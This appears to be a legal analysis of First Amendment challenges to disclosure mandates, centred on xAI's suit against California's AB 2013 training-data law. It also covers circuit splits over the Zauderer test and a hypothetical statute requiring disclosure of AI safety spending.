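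xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the duty to publish began. Its January motion for a preliminary injunction called AB 2013 "unconstitutional several times over", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The company argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, denied the motion on March 4, 2026. A legal blog reprinted much of his reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*.

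Bernal relied on the Ninth Circuit's practice of treating a disclosure as commercial when it gives people information about an actual or potential transaction. A training data summary helps people decide whether to use one company's model or a competitor's. He gave the example of a user who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data so they can judge whether the model is reliable enough, and he saw nothing political in that.

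xAI thought the law did have a political aim. It argued that California wanted to influence what AI models say by putting pressure on developers over their data, and it pointed to a passage about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal found that these words came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically slanted. But that was only one of many uses, and he thought customers were entitled to consider it.

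His reasoning needs a limit, because information can help a customer choose without being commercial, as Smith had pointed out with his example of managers' political affiliations. AB 2013 is easier to defend because training data, unlike managers' politics, is part of how a developer makes the product. For example, a person can judge a medical chatbot by whether it was trained on medical journals.

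### Why he used Central Hudson, and what remained unproven

Bernal found that the summaries were commercial speech, then considered the *Zauderer* test. He wrote that xAI had named it as the standard, presumably as a fallback. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. But the Supreme Court had made only limited use of the test outside rules about misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was even further from *Zauderer*'s original setting. He therefore chose intermediate scrutiny.

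xAI disputed the state's interest, arguing that it was "far from clear" that the information had any value to consumers. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it. But he noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and wrote that further litigation might show that California wanted more than "transparency for its own sake".

He was equally tentative about fit, allowing that xAI might be able to show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires.

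This is the weakest part of the order. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must justify its law. Bernal had little evidence either way and counted that against xAI because it was asking for the injunction. If the burden of proof falls on the state at this stage too, the lack of evidence should have counted against California. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI made this kind of objection in its opening brief on appeal, arguing that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might someday prove.

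One answer is that California was addressing an information asymmetry, an interest that Judge Koh had accepted in the Oregon case. A person choosing a chatbot can test its answers but can't see the data it was trained on. But the user's need for this information is less obvious than that of Oregon's drug buyers, who wanted cost figures to negotiate prices.

### Trade secrets and vagueness

Bernal also found that xAI was unlikely to win on its other two claims. In its trade secret claim, xAI argued that publishing information about its datasets would take its property without compensation. The claim depends on how much AB 2013 makes a developer reveal. Describing the data as "public web pages" reveals very little, while listing the exact websites a developer found most useful might save a competitor months of work.

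Bernal criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would probably have to explain why its own would reveal more.

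xAI's best point on trade secrets is about timing. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, more than two years before the law passed. In the pesticide case that Koh relied on, a company that submitted data after 1978 knew in advance that the government might publish it. A developer that trained a model in 2023 had no such warning from AB 2013.

xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define terms such as "high-level summary", "dataset" and "data point", and because its list of twelve topics is not complete. Bernal answered that the list makes the duty clear enough, and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He wanted more evidence on the harder question of whether the law covers only data used in training or all data used in a system's development. He declined to consider whether xAI would have to report on systems it licensed from others,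 because the company had brought an as-applied challenge and had not said that it licensed any.

### The appeal: whether a web page is like a report to the state

xAI appealed in March 2026, in case No. 26-1591. It wants strict scrutiny, so its first task is to show that the summaries are not commercial speech. It argued in its opening brief that the category covers only speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". It took this definition from the Supreme Court's case about the mushroom company. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by 28 scholars and groups, pointed out that xAI had left out the word before it. The Court had written that commercial speech is "usually" defined that way.

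xAI also argued that it had no economic motive to publish the summaries. As Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology noted, Koh had already rejected that kind of argument in the Oregon case.

xAI's attempt to distinguish the Oregon ruling is more promising. Drug makers there report to a state agency, which decides what to post, while AB 2013 makes AI developers publish on their own websites. The nonprofit's brief replied that most of the Oregon reports also end up online. This answers only part of the objection, because Koh had counted it in Oregon's favor that the state published the information itself and did not interfere with the companies' own communications. California can't make that argument about AB 2013. It could have collected the summaries and posted them, much as Justice Brennan had recommended for charity fundraisers in 1988.

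Still, requiring an AI developer to post a summary on its website intrudes only slightly on its speech. The fundraisers in 1988 had to state a damaging figure before they could ask for money, whereas the developer can put its summary on a page that most users will never visit, and its chatbot does not have to mention it.

### The appeal: facts about data, or opinions about it

xAI compares AB 2013 to AB 587, the social media law. The comparison is weak for most of the twelve topics, since the date on which a developer first used a dataset has no politics. That is why xAI focuses on how the data furthers the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered that "there is no controversy around why developers clean data".

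That is usually right but may be too broad. A developer that removed duplicate pages has nothing controversial to report, but one that removed posts it considered hateful or politically extreme has made the kind of judgment that Smith protected in *X Corp.* Still, AB 2013 does not name any disfavored category, and the developer could describe its purpose in its own general terms. If a court found topic 9 too intrusive, it could block the duty to explain the purpose of the cleaning and leave the duty to report the cleaning itself.

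California describes the summaries as facts about products. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the attorney general calls them "classic commercial speech" in a brief. According to Popular AI, the state also argues that the information helps people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from. This argument brings California closer to the motive that xAI has alleged from the start. The state's safest examples are gaps in a model's knowledge, such as those of a medical chatbot that was trained on adults' records and is unreliable for children.

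### The appeal: which test, and whose interests count

California's supporters want the Ninth Circuit to use the *Zauderer* test that Bernal declined to apply. xAI wants the test limited to misleading advertising. The Knight Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, argued in a July 22 brief that courts should review transparency laws less strictly when those laws promote the free flow of accurate information about commercial products. It saw no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdened xAI's speech. The institute asked the court to affirm Bernal's order only on the First Amendment claim, according to the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

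The institute wrote that such laws help people make informed decisions as "both consumers and citizens". The reference to citizens could be a problem in court, because the more a summary serves public debate about AI instead of a choice between products, the easier it is for xAI to call it noncommercial. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relied more on customers, such as parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data included images of child abuse, and financial advisers with duties to their clients.

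The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit that also supported AB 2013, connected it directly to AI safety. CAIDP argued that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. It warned in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that without data transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed such data. Topic 9 might reveal the removal if the developer explained why it filtered its data, but a high-level summary would not show whether the filtering worked.

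### The November hearing

xAI filed its last brief on September 4. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors which data to collect. California had answered that the company had not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish.

At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. xAI had raised the same concern in its Supreme Court brief in the drug pricing case. AB 2013 makes the question harder for California to answer, because a summary must address the twelve listed topics but is "not limited to" them. The state can reply that "high-level" limits the detail required, and that everything in a summary must concern the datasets behind a product the public can use.

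### What the climate ruling means for the panel

A published Ninth Circuit opinion binds later panels of that court on the legal questions it decides, unless the Supreme Court or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges overrules it. The climate ruling therefore limits what the xAI panel can decide, even though that ruling was preliminary and concerned a different law.

Judge Nguyen's opinion helps California in two ways. First, she held that facts about a company's own operations can be commercial speech even when they are not tied to a particular sale or investment. Training data is more closely linked to a transaction than emissions are, because it shapes the product the customer is choosing. Second, she accepted that reducing an information asymmetry is a substantial interest. She was writing about investors, so xAI can argue that chatbot users need less protection, especially if they pay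 nothing. That argument could weaken the state's interest but would not make it improper.

Her reasons for blocking Scope 3 reporting partly support xAI. She objected to making companies report on the conduct of outsiders, which they would have to estimate. Training data often comes from outsiders too, and a developer that copied billions of web pages can't know every owner. But AB 2013 requires developers to report what they themselves collected and used, and it allows ranges for the size of the datasets. They don't have to report how a newspaper wrote its articles or whether the articles were true. Most of the twelve topics are therefore closer to a company's report of its own emissions than to its estimate of its suppliers' emissions.

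The ruling against SB 261 is relevant mainly to AB 2013's two questions about purpose. SB 261 required companies to predict political events and consider changing their strategies. AB 2013 requires developers to explain why they used or cleaned data they already have. Those explanations concern past decisions, as do the reasons for a buyback or a drug's price increase, so the panel could treat them as facts about the developer.

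Nguyen did not decide whether the *Zauderer* test applies to reports like these, so the climate ruling does not settle that question for the xAI panel. The panel could also avoid the question, as Koh and Nguyen did, by finding that the law passes intermediate scrutiny. That would be harder than in the climate case, where California had studies showing that emissions fell after companies had to report them. California has no comparable figures on how people use training data summaries, but it may not need them if its aim is only to inform people.

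### Where the case stands

As of November 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit had not issued a decision, and Bernal had paused the case in his court until it did. AB 2013 remains in force. xAI seeks protection only for itself, so an injunction would not directly free other developers from the law, but they could rely on the court's reasoning in their own suits.

The grounds for a ruling may matter more than who wins. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts warned that a broad First Amendment decision could threaten other states' AI disclosure laws, while a decision on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. xAI has also brought a constitutional challenge outside California, suing over Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026).

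If the panel simply agrees with Bernal that xAI has not yet shown it is likely to win, the case will return to him. xAI could then try to prove that the summaries are too vague to help anyone choose a product. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its trade secret claim, which requires it to show that a summary would reveal something valuable to competitors. Conversely, if California accepts more general summaries, it will be safer on trade secrets but will find it harder to prove that the summaries help consumers.

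## Where courts disagree about the lenient test

xAI's case may force the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the *Zauderer* test covers a page on a developer's own website. Other appeals courts have already given conflicting answers to that question. They also disagree about what makes a disclosure "uncontroversial" and about how much proof a government needs. Lawyers call such a disagreement a circuit split. Until the Supreme Court resolves it, the same disclosure mandate can be lawful in one part of the country and unconstitutional in another.

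### Advertisements and labels, or any fact about a business

The narrowest reading of the lenient test comes from the D.C. Circuit's 2015 conflict minerals ruling, which confined the test to advertising and point-of-sale labels. Hospitals lost when they asked the same court in 2020 to apply that limit to their price lists.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires every hospital to publish "a list" of its "standard charges". At first, hospitals could comply by publishing their official prices, which almost nobody pays. Insurers negotiate their own rates, and patients who pay for themselves, fewer than 10 percent of the total, often get a discount. In 2019 the Secretary of Health and Human Services ordered hospitals to publish the rates negotiated with each insurer too, along with their standard cash prices. Hospitals had to post a machine-readable file and a plainer list of 300 services that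 patients can schedule in advance.

Suppose a hospital's official price for a scan is $3,000, but one insurer has bargained it down to $900 and another to $1,400. A patient with the second insurer who pays 20 percent of her bills could work out that she will owe about $280. Before the rule, she would usually have learned this from the bill.

In *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2020), Judge David Tatel upheld the rule three days before it took effect. He applied the *Zauderer* test because the hospitals' rates, like Philip Zauderer's fees, were facts about the terms of the services they offered. The hospitals complained that compiling the rates would cost too much, but Tatel answered that the test concerns burdens on speech, not expense. The rule did not make hospitals endorse any view, and they could add their own message to the same file.

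The hospitals also relied on the 2015 limit. Tatel replied that the D.C. Circuit "has not so limited the standard", and cited a 2017 case in which it applied the test to corrective statements on a tobacco company's website. The conflict minerals rule was different, he wrote, because it made companies "express certain views" about their own products, which disclosing a price does not do.

Tatel did not acknowledge that Judge Randolph had relied mainly on the 2015 limit itself and had offered the point about moral views only as a fallback. One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so a company could still argue that the limit binds the court. It could also argue that a price list is much closer to a label than a supply-chain report is, because patients consult the list before they buy.

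The Fifth Circuit has gone further than Tatel by applying the lenient test to buyback explanations in securities filings. Judge Bernal was more cautious in the training data case. The narrow reading fits what the Supreme Court has upheld. Apart from *Zauderer*, the main example is *Milavetz* (2010), which let Congress require certain bankruptcy advisers to identify themselves as debt relief agencies in their advertisements.

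The narrow reading is flawed because it favors businesses that say nothing. A hospital that never advertises its prices would get more protection from disclosure mandates than one that advertises them incompletely, although the first hospital's patients know even less.

The appeals courts have come closer to agreement on whether the government must be trying to prevent deception. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that any legitimate government interest is enough, and listed the First, Second, Sixth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits as agreeing.

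### What has to be free of controversy

That case also produced the fullest attempt so far to define "uncontroversial". In 2009 Congress ordered picture warnings covering the top half of both sides of every cigarette pack and a fifth of every cigarette advertisement. Two appeals courts reached opposite results in 2012. The Sixth Circuit upheld the statute before any final pictures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were in force. It wrote that facts can "disconcert, displease, provoke an emotional response, spark controversy" and still be facts.

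The D.C. Circuit then struck down the FDA's first set of pictures, which included a dead body and a crying woman and all carried the phone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. The court thought that viewers could misread them and that the FDA mainly wanted to provoke emotion. The Sixth Circuit had asked whether the warnings conveyed facts, while the D.C. Circuit looked at the message the pictures sent.

The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven new warnings. Each pairs a sentence, such as "Smoking causes cataracts, which can lead to blindness", with a realistic picture by a medical illustrator. A trial judge in Texas blocked them because people can read different things into a picture. For example, someone might take a picture about heart disease to mean that open-heart surgery is the usual treatment.

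Judge Jerry Smith, who had written the buyback opinion a few months earlier, reversed that decision for the Fifth Circuit. He reasoned that smokers would see each picture together with its sentence, which makes the meaning clear. He then defined both halves of the *Zauderer* phrase. A statement is "factual" if evidence could prove it false, even if it is untrue. It is controversial if it has been disproved or its truth is unsettled, or if its subject inherently raises a live political dispute.

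The cigarette warnings passed the test. The companies did not deny that smoking causes the diseases, or claim that the warnings were part of a national political debate. They merely disliked the warnings, and Smith noted that if dislike were enough, the government could never require any disclosure.

The political part of his definition is hard to apply. He needed it to account for *NIFLA*, the abortion notice case, but his own court had already called content moderation disclosures uncontroversial, so he added that a connection to a political dispute is not enough by itself to make a disclosure controversial. Later judges have one example on each side and little guidance for cases in between.

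The hospital rule shows why a disclosure's subject alone can't determine whether the lenient test applies. The rule covers all of a hospital's services, so a hospital that performs abortions has to list what it charges for them. It would be odd to apply a stricter test to that price than to the others on the list. It is more workable to ask whether the company has to take a side, which is roughly what the Ninth Circuit asked about notices on cell phone radiation.

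Some judges consider only whether a required statement is factual. Companies can reasonably object that a legislature can turn accurate statements into an accusation by choosing which ones a company must make and how prominently. Smith thought that concern had nothing to do with whether a statement is factual. He gave the example of a law requiring Volkswagen to say in its advertisements that the Nazis committed genocide. He thought a court would probably still apply the *Zauderer* test, although the government might be unable to justify the law. His approach therefore relies on the requirement that a disclosure be justified to block laws that single out a company for shame.

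RJRT's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), filed by R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco companies, argued that Smith's ruling conflicted with decisions of the D.C. and Ninth Circuits, and that the new warnings were materially identical to the ones the D.C. Circuit had rejected. That overstates the conflict, because the new pictures show medical conditions, and Smith thought they would pass even under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. But Smith's court and the D.C. Circuit do disagree about whether a picture's emotional force counts against it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2024. The companies' other objections to the rule had already gone back to the trial judge.

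The law professor Rebecca Tushnet wrote in *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings* (2024) that she would have thought the result unlikely five years earlier. She attributed it to a "sudden shift in the political valence" of commercial speech law. The shift probably happened partly because conservative states had begun to pass their own disclosure mandates, such as Texas's law on social media.

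### How much proof the government needs

The FDA's two attempts also show how much a government's stated aim matters. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit assumed that the aim was to reduce smoking and did not find "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would do so. The FDA said its 2020 warnings were meant to help people understand the health effects of smoking. It tested whether the warnings raised awareness, and Smith found the results sufficient. He left the companies' criticisms of the studies for the separate claim about rulemaking.

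Tatel asked for little proof in the hospital case, writing that judges need not engage in "evidentiary parsing" when a disclosure is meant to inform customers about a product. The Secretary had consumer complaints, studies of similar state programs and an analysis of the industry. The hospitals objected that most insured patients could not calculate their final bill from the negotiated rate alone. Tatel was satisfied that the rates would help, partly because other businesses could use them to build price comparison tools, as travel websites do with air fares.

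PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, part of its pending challenge to Oregon's drug pricing law, argues that courts should demand more of the government. It relies on the conflict minerals ruling and on *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy*, a 1996 Second Circuit decision. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state argued only that shoppers wanted to know, and did not claim that the milk was unhealthy. The Second Circuit sided with the dairy companies, warning that if courts did not demand evidence, there would be "no end to the information that states could require".

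PhRMA also repeats Kavanaugh's warning from the meat labeling case that a general interest in informing buyers would justify any mandate, since every disclosure informs them.

Kavanaugh was right about the circularity, but that does not mean a government must prove some further effect, such as lower prices. A court can instead ask why buyers need the information. The Second Circuit moved in that direction in 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labels for products containing mercury and limited *Amestoy* to laws based only on consumer curiosity. Judge Koh took a similar approach in the Oregon case.

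The split over proof is therefore narrower than PhRMA suggests, although the Oregon Attorney General goes too far in denying that one exists. PhRMA argues in its reply brief that the D.C. Circuit demands much more than common sense, but it does not mention the hospital ruling, in which Tatel wrote that courts have accepted "simple common sense" even under tests stricter than *Zauderer*. The conflict minerals ruling still supports demanding more proof, and a challenger in the D.C. Circuit could cite it against any mandate meant to change how companies behave.

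### The listener's interest and the speaker's

These disputes are hard to settle partly because judges and scholars disagree about why the Constitution protects commercial speech. Robert Post, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2015 that it does so because the audience needs the information a seller provides. In his view, a disclosure mandate adds to that information, while a ban takes it away. In political debate, by contrast, the speaker's freedom matters in its own right, so compelling speech can be as harmful as censoring it.

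On this view, requiring a factual disclosure rarely violates the First Amendment. The exceptions are disclosures that mislead people or are so burdensome that companies stop advertising. Justice White reasoned similarly in *Zauderer*.

The opposing view is that compelled speech wrongs the speaker regardless of what the audience learns. It draws on the flag salute case and on *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, applies *Wooley*'s "right to refrain from speaking at all" to drug makers. He also argues that legislators overuse disclosure because it lets them appear to act on a problem while companies pay to fill in the forms, and because voters see the tradeoffs less clearly than they would with price controls.

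Jonathan Adler, another law professor, argued more narrowly in 2016 that consumers' "right to know" did not by itself justify compelling a company to speak. He thought the government needed a weightier reason, such as protecting health.

The speaker's side is more convincing for a man with a religious objection to a motto than for a corporation required to report its costs. The injury Morgan stresses most is that competitors would learn how a drug maker sets its prices. That harm is real, but it comes from losing a secret, and the company would suffer it just as much if an official leaked the documents. The Fifth Amendment already offers a claim for it.

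Post's theory also has a weakness, since it gives no obvious reason to refuse customers who want to know how a company's directors vote. Its defenders need a further rule for deciding which information belongs to a commercial transaction, and courts have not agreed on one.

### Signs of interest at the Supreme Court

Justice Thomas has long doubted the lenient test. When the Court upheld the bankruptcy disclosures in 2010, he wrote separately that he was willing to reexamine *Zauderer*, and in the 2024 social media case he called for the Court to reconsider it. Justice Kavanaugh's opinions offer support to both sides. His warning in the meat labeling case helps companies, but in a 2020 robocall case he wrote for a plurality that the ruling was not meant to affect "traditional or ordinary economic regulation of commercial activity". Tatel quoted that phrase when he refused to apply strict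 scrutiny to the rule requiring hospitals to disclose prices.

Companies keep raising the split with the Supreme Court. The drug makers' petition raises it, and the Court has asked for the federal government's views on that petition. *CRN Supreme Court Petition Notes Circuit Courts' Split* (Spicer, 2026) reports that a challenge to New York's age limits on certain sales also raised the disagreement over compelled commercial speech.

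Most recently, on November 16, 2026, the Court declined to hear a challenge to California's requirement that continuing education courses for doctors discuss implicit bias, meaning prejudice that people do not know they have. The Ninth Circuit had held that the courses were the government's own speech, so no First Amendment test applied. Thomas (2026), in *Khatibi v. Yip*, dissented from the refusal, joined by Justice Samuel Alito. He objected that free speech protections do not "give way simply because a State heavily regulates speech". Justice Gorsuch also voted to take the case, leaving it one vote short of the four it needed.

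*Khatibi* shows that at least three justices want to look more closely at laws that compel speech in regulated professions. However, the case was not about the *Zauderer* test, and a required lesson on a disputed idea is very different from a price list. There is less evidence that a majority would abandon the lenient test, since the Court restated it with apparent approval in *Chiles* the same year.

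### The mandates side by side

In the cases covered so far, courts ruled against every mandate they reviewed under strict scrutiny. All but one of the mandates reviewed under the *Zauderer* test survived the speech claim, and results under intermediate scrutiny were mixed. Several of these rulings are preliminary.

| Mandate and court | What the company had to say | To whom | Test | Result on the speech claim |
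|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's advertisement (Supreme Court, 1985) | Clients who lose may owe costs | Readers | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Charity fundraisers (Supreme Court, 1988) | Average share passed on to charity | Donors, before the appeal | Strict | Struck down |
| Calorie counts (Second Circuit, 2009) | Calories in each item | Diners | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Payments to governments (D.C. district court, 2013) | Payments by project | The public, through the SEC | None | No ruling; rule vacated on other grounds |
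| Meat labels (D.C. Circuit, 2014) | Where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered | Shoppers | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Conflict minerals (D.C. Circuit, 2015) | Products "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | The SEC and website readers | Intermediate | Phrase struck down |
| Licensed pregnancy clinics (Supreme Court, 2018) | The state offers low-cost abortion and other care | Clients | At least intermediate | Likely unconstitutional |
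| Unlicensed pregnancy centers (Supreme Court, 2018) | The center has no medical license | Clients and readers of advertisements | *Zauderer*, assumed to apply | Likely unconstitutional |
| Hospital prices (D.C. Circuit, 2020) | Rates negotiated with each insurer | The public, online | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Share buybacks (Fifth Circuit, 2023) | Reasons for the buyback | Investors, in SEC filings | *Zauderer* | Upheld; rule vacated on other grounds |
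| Cigarette warnings (Fifth Circuit, 2024) | Health effects, with pictures | Smokers and readers of advertisements | *Zauderer* | Upheld; other claims sent back |
| SEC climate rule (Eighth Circuit) | Climate risks and some emissions | Investors, in SEC filings | None | No ruling; repeal proposed |
| Content moderation, AB 587 (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Policies and figures on hate speech and similar categories | California's attorney general | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
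| Oregon drug costs (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Costs, profits and reasons for price increases | A state agency, which posts most of it | Intermediate | Upheld; petition pending |
| AI training data, AB 2013 (California federal court, 2026) | Summary of training data | The public, on the developer's website | Intermediate | Injunction denied; appeal pending |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions, SB 253 (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | The company's own emissions and those from energy it buys | The public | Intermediate | Injunction denied |
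| Scope 3 emissions, SB 253 (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | The public | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate risk, SB 261 (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Financial risks from climate change and the company's response | The public | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |

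## Which test would govern a law on AI safety spending

No court has ruled on a requirement that an AI developer report what it spends on safety, and no American law appears to contain one yet. But each way of asking for the information resembles a mandate that judges have already reviewed, so the earlier cases allow a prediction. Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a requirement to report a plain dollar figure and strict scrutiny to a requirement that the developer judge its own budget.

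### What current AI laws ask about money

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its unreleased models from theft. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists these duties along with incident reports and whistleblower protections, and none of them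 requires a spending figure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The heaviest duties fall on companies above the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, so the reporting duties could become more detailed (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits, which ML Strategies calls the first such state requirement.

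These laws ask what a developer does about safety. Money matters mainly in deciding which companies are big enough to cover.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, came closer to requiring disclosure of spending. It classified developers as large if, over the previous 36 months, they had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures". The bill did not require anyone to publish the amount, but the government would have published a list of large developers, which would have revealed that each had spent at least $1 billion.

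The bill's definition of these expenditures combined "training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation" in a single total. Nobody therefore had to decide which spending made a model safer and which made it more capable, the hardest question for a safety spending law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no separate report on safety spending.

Another proposal in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require disclosures about training data, intended uses and known risks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). By December 4, Congress also had a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, which *The strongest AI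 bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the three serious frontier AI bills. Legislators could revise any of these proposals to require disclosure of safety spending.

States may also act first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped them from adding transparency duties on catastrophic AI risk, which might have ruled out a state law on AI safety spending. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

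### An invented statute with four clauses

The statute below is an invented illustration. It would apply to developers above SB 53's revenue line and make them post four items on their websites each year:

1. The dollars the developer spent on safety last year, taken from its own accounts.
2. Its safety spending as a share of its research spending, under a definition of safety written into the statute.
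3. What its contractors, cloud providers and grantees spent on safety.
4. An explanation of why the amount is adequate. A developer whose share is below 10 percent may instead post the sentence "This developer's safety spending is below the recommended level."

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*), so a challenge would probably reach the Ninth Circuit.

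| Clause | Closest precedent | Likely test in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dollars spent | Drug makers' safety research costs; Scope 1 emissions | Intermediate |
| 2. Share of research spending | Charity fundraisers' percentage | Intermediate, with more doubt |
| 3. Spending by outsiders | Scope 3 emissions | Strict, except for sums the developer itself paid |
| 4. Explanation or prescribed sentence | SB 261; the conflict minerals phrase | Strict |

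### Dollars spent on safety

To defend the first clause, a state would start with Oregon's drug pricing law, which requires drug makers to report what they spend on continuing safety research. Judge Koh treated those reports as commercial speech. The state would then cite the climate ruling, in which Judge Nguyen treated a company's reports of its own emissions as commercial speech. A developer's safety spending last year is also a past fact about its own operations.

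Neither case completely fits a law on AI safety spending. Oregon asks about a single drug whose price has just gone up, while a developer's safety budget may cover every model it sells, models it never releases and research it gives away. The climate ruling did not require a link to one product, but it relied on how emissions can affect investors' returns. A safety spending law would combine the subject matter of the Oregon case with the company-wide scope of the climate case, and no court has approved that combination.

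Part of Koh's reasoning could also help a challenger. She thought nobody would discuss a drug's distribution costs except in connection with selling the drug. But people constantly discuss AI safety research without selling anything. Developers publish papers about it, and legislators and academics argue about whether companies do enough. A challenger could argue that a safety budget belongs to that debate, which would make the report noncommercial speech and subject the law to strict scrutiny.

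The state's best reply is that safety work shapes the product. A hospital choosing between two models might want to know how much each developer spends on testing. Judge Bernal accepted a similar argument about training data. But a budget is less directly related to the product than training data is, and the hospital would learn more from the test results than from what the tests cost. The state also needs to show more than a possible influence on customers, which the Ninth Circuit found insufficient in the content moderation case.

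Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures that explain how a product works and disclosures that imply harm or undercut the company's message. A dollar figure for safety spending is hard to classify this way because it explains little about the model, but a low figure could embarrass a company that advertises its caution.

Even a figure from the developer's own books depends on accounting choices. Suppose the developer buys $300 million of computer chips for safety research and expects them to last five years. Its accounts might show a cost of $60 million a year, even though it paid the full amount in the first year. The July U.S. House of Representatives bill counted amounts "paid or incurred" regardless of how a company books them, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls that deliberate. A court is unlikely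 to treat this kind of accounting choice as an opinion, since companies make similar ones in every annual report.

Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely test, because Koh and Nguyen both applied it to numbers that companies could take largely from their own records. Two pending cases could change that. In the drug makers' case, Judge Bea would have applied strict scrutiny to their cost figures, and the Supreme Court may still take up their petition. In the training data case, xAI (now SpaceXAI) could win a broad ruling. Transformer names SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act among the laws such a ruling could affect, and a spending requirement would be at least as vulnerable.

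### Whether investors strengthen the link to a transaction

If a safety budget is only loosely connected to any product, the state could try to connect it to the sale of shares. Anthropic now makes securities filings, and *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (Faisal, 2026) described Anthropic's initial public offering as a record. People deciding whether to buy its shares are considering an actual transaction, and the company chose to ask the public for money.

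If a developer with $20 billion in annual costs spends $200 million on safety, eliminating the safety budget would cut its costs by only 1 percent and do little for profits. The figure would therefore have to matter to those investors because of what it suggests about risk. A serious accident could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

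Safety spending is a poor measure of risk. A developer might spend heavily because it is careful or because its models are unusually dangerous, and it might waste the money in either case. A lender can multiply a company's emissions by a possible carbon tax to estimate what the tax would cost the company, but nobody can do a similar calculation with a safety budget.

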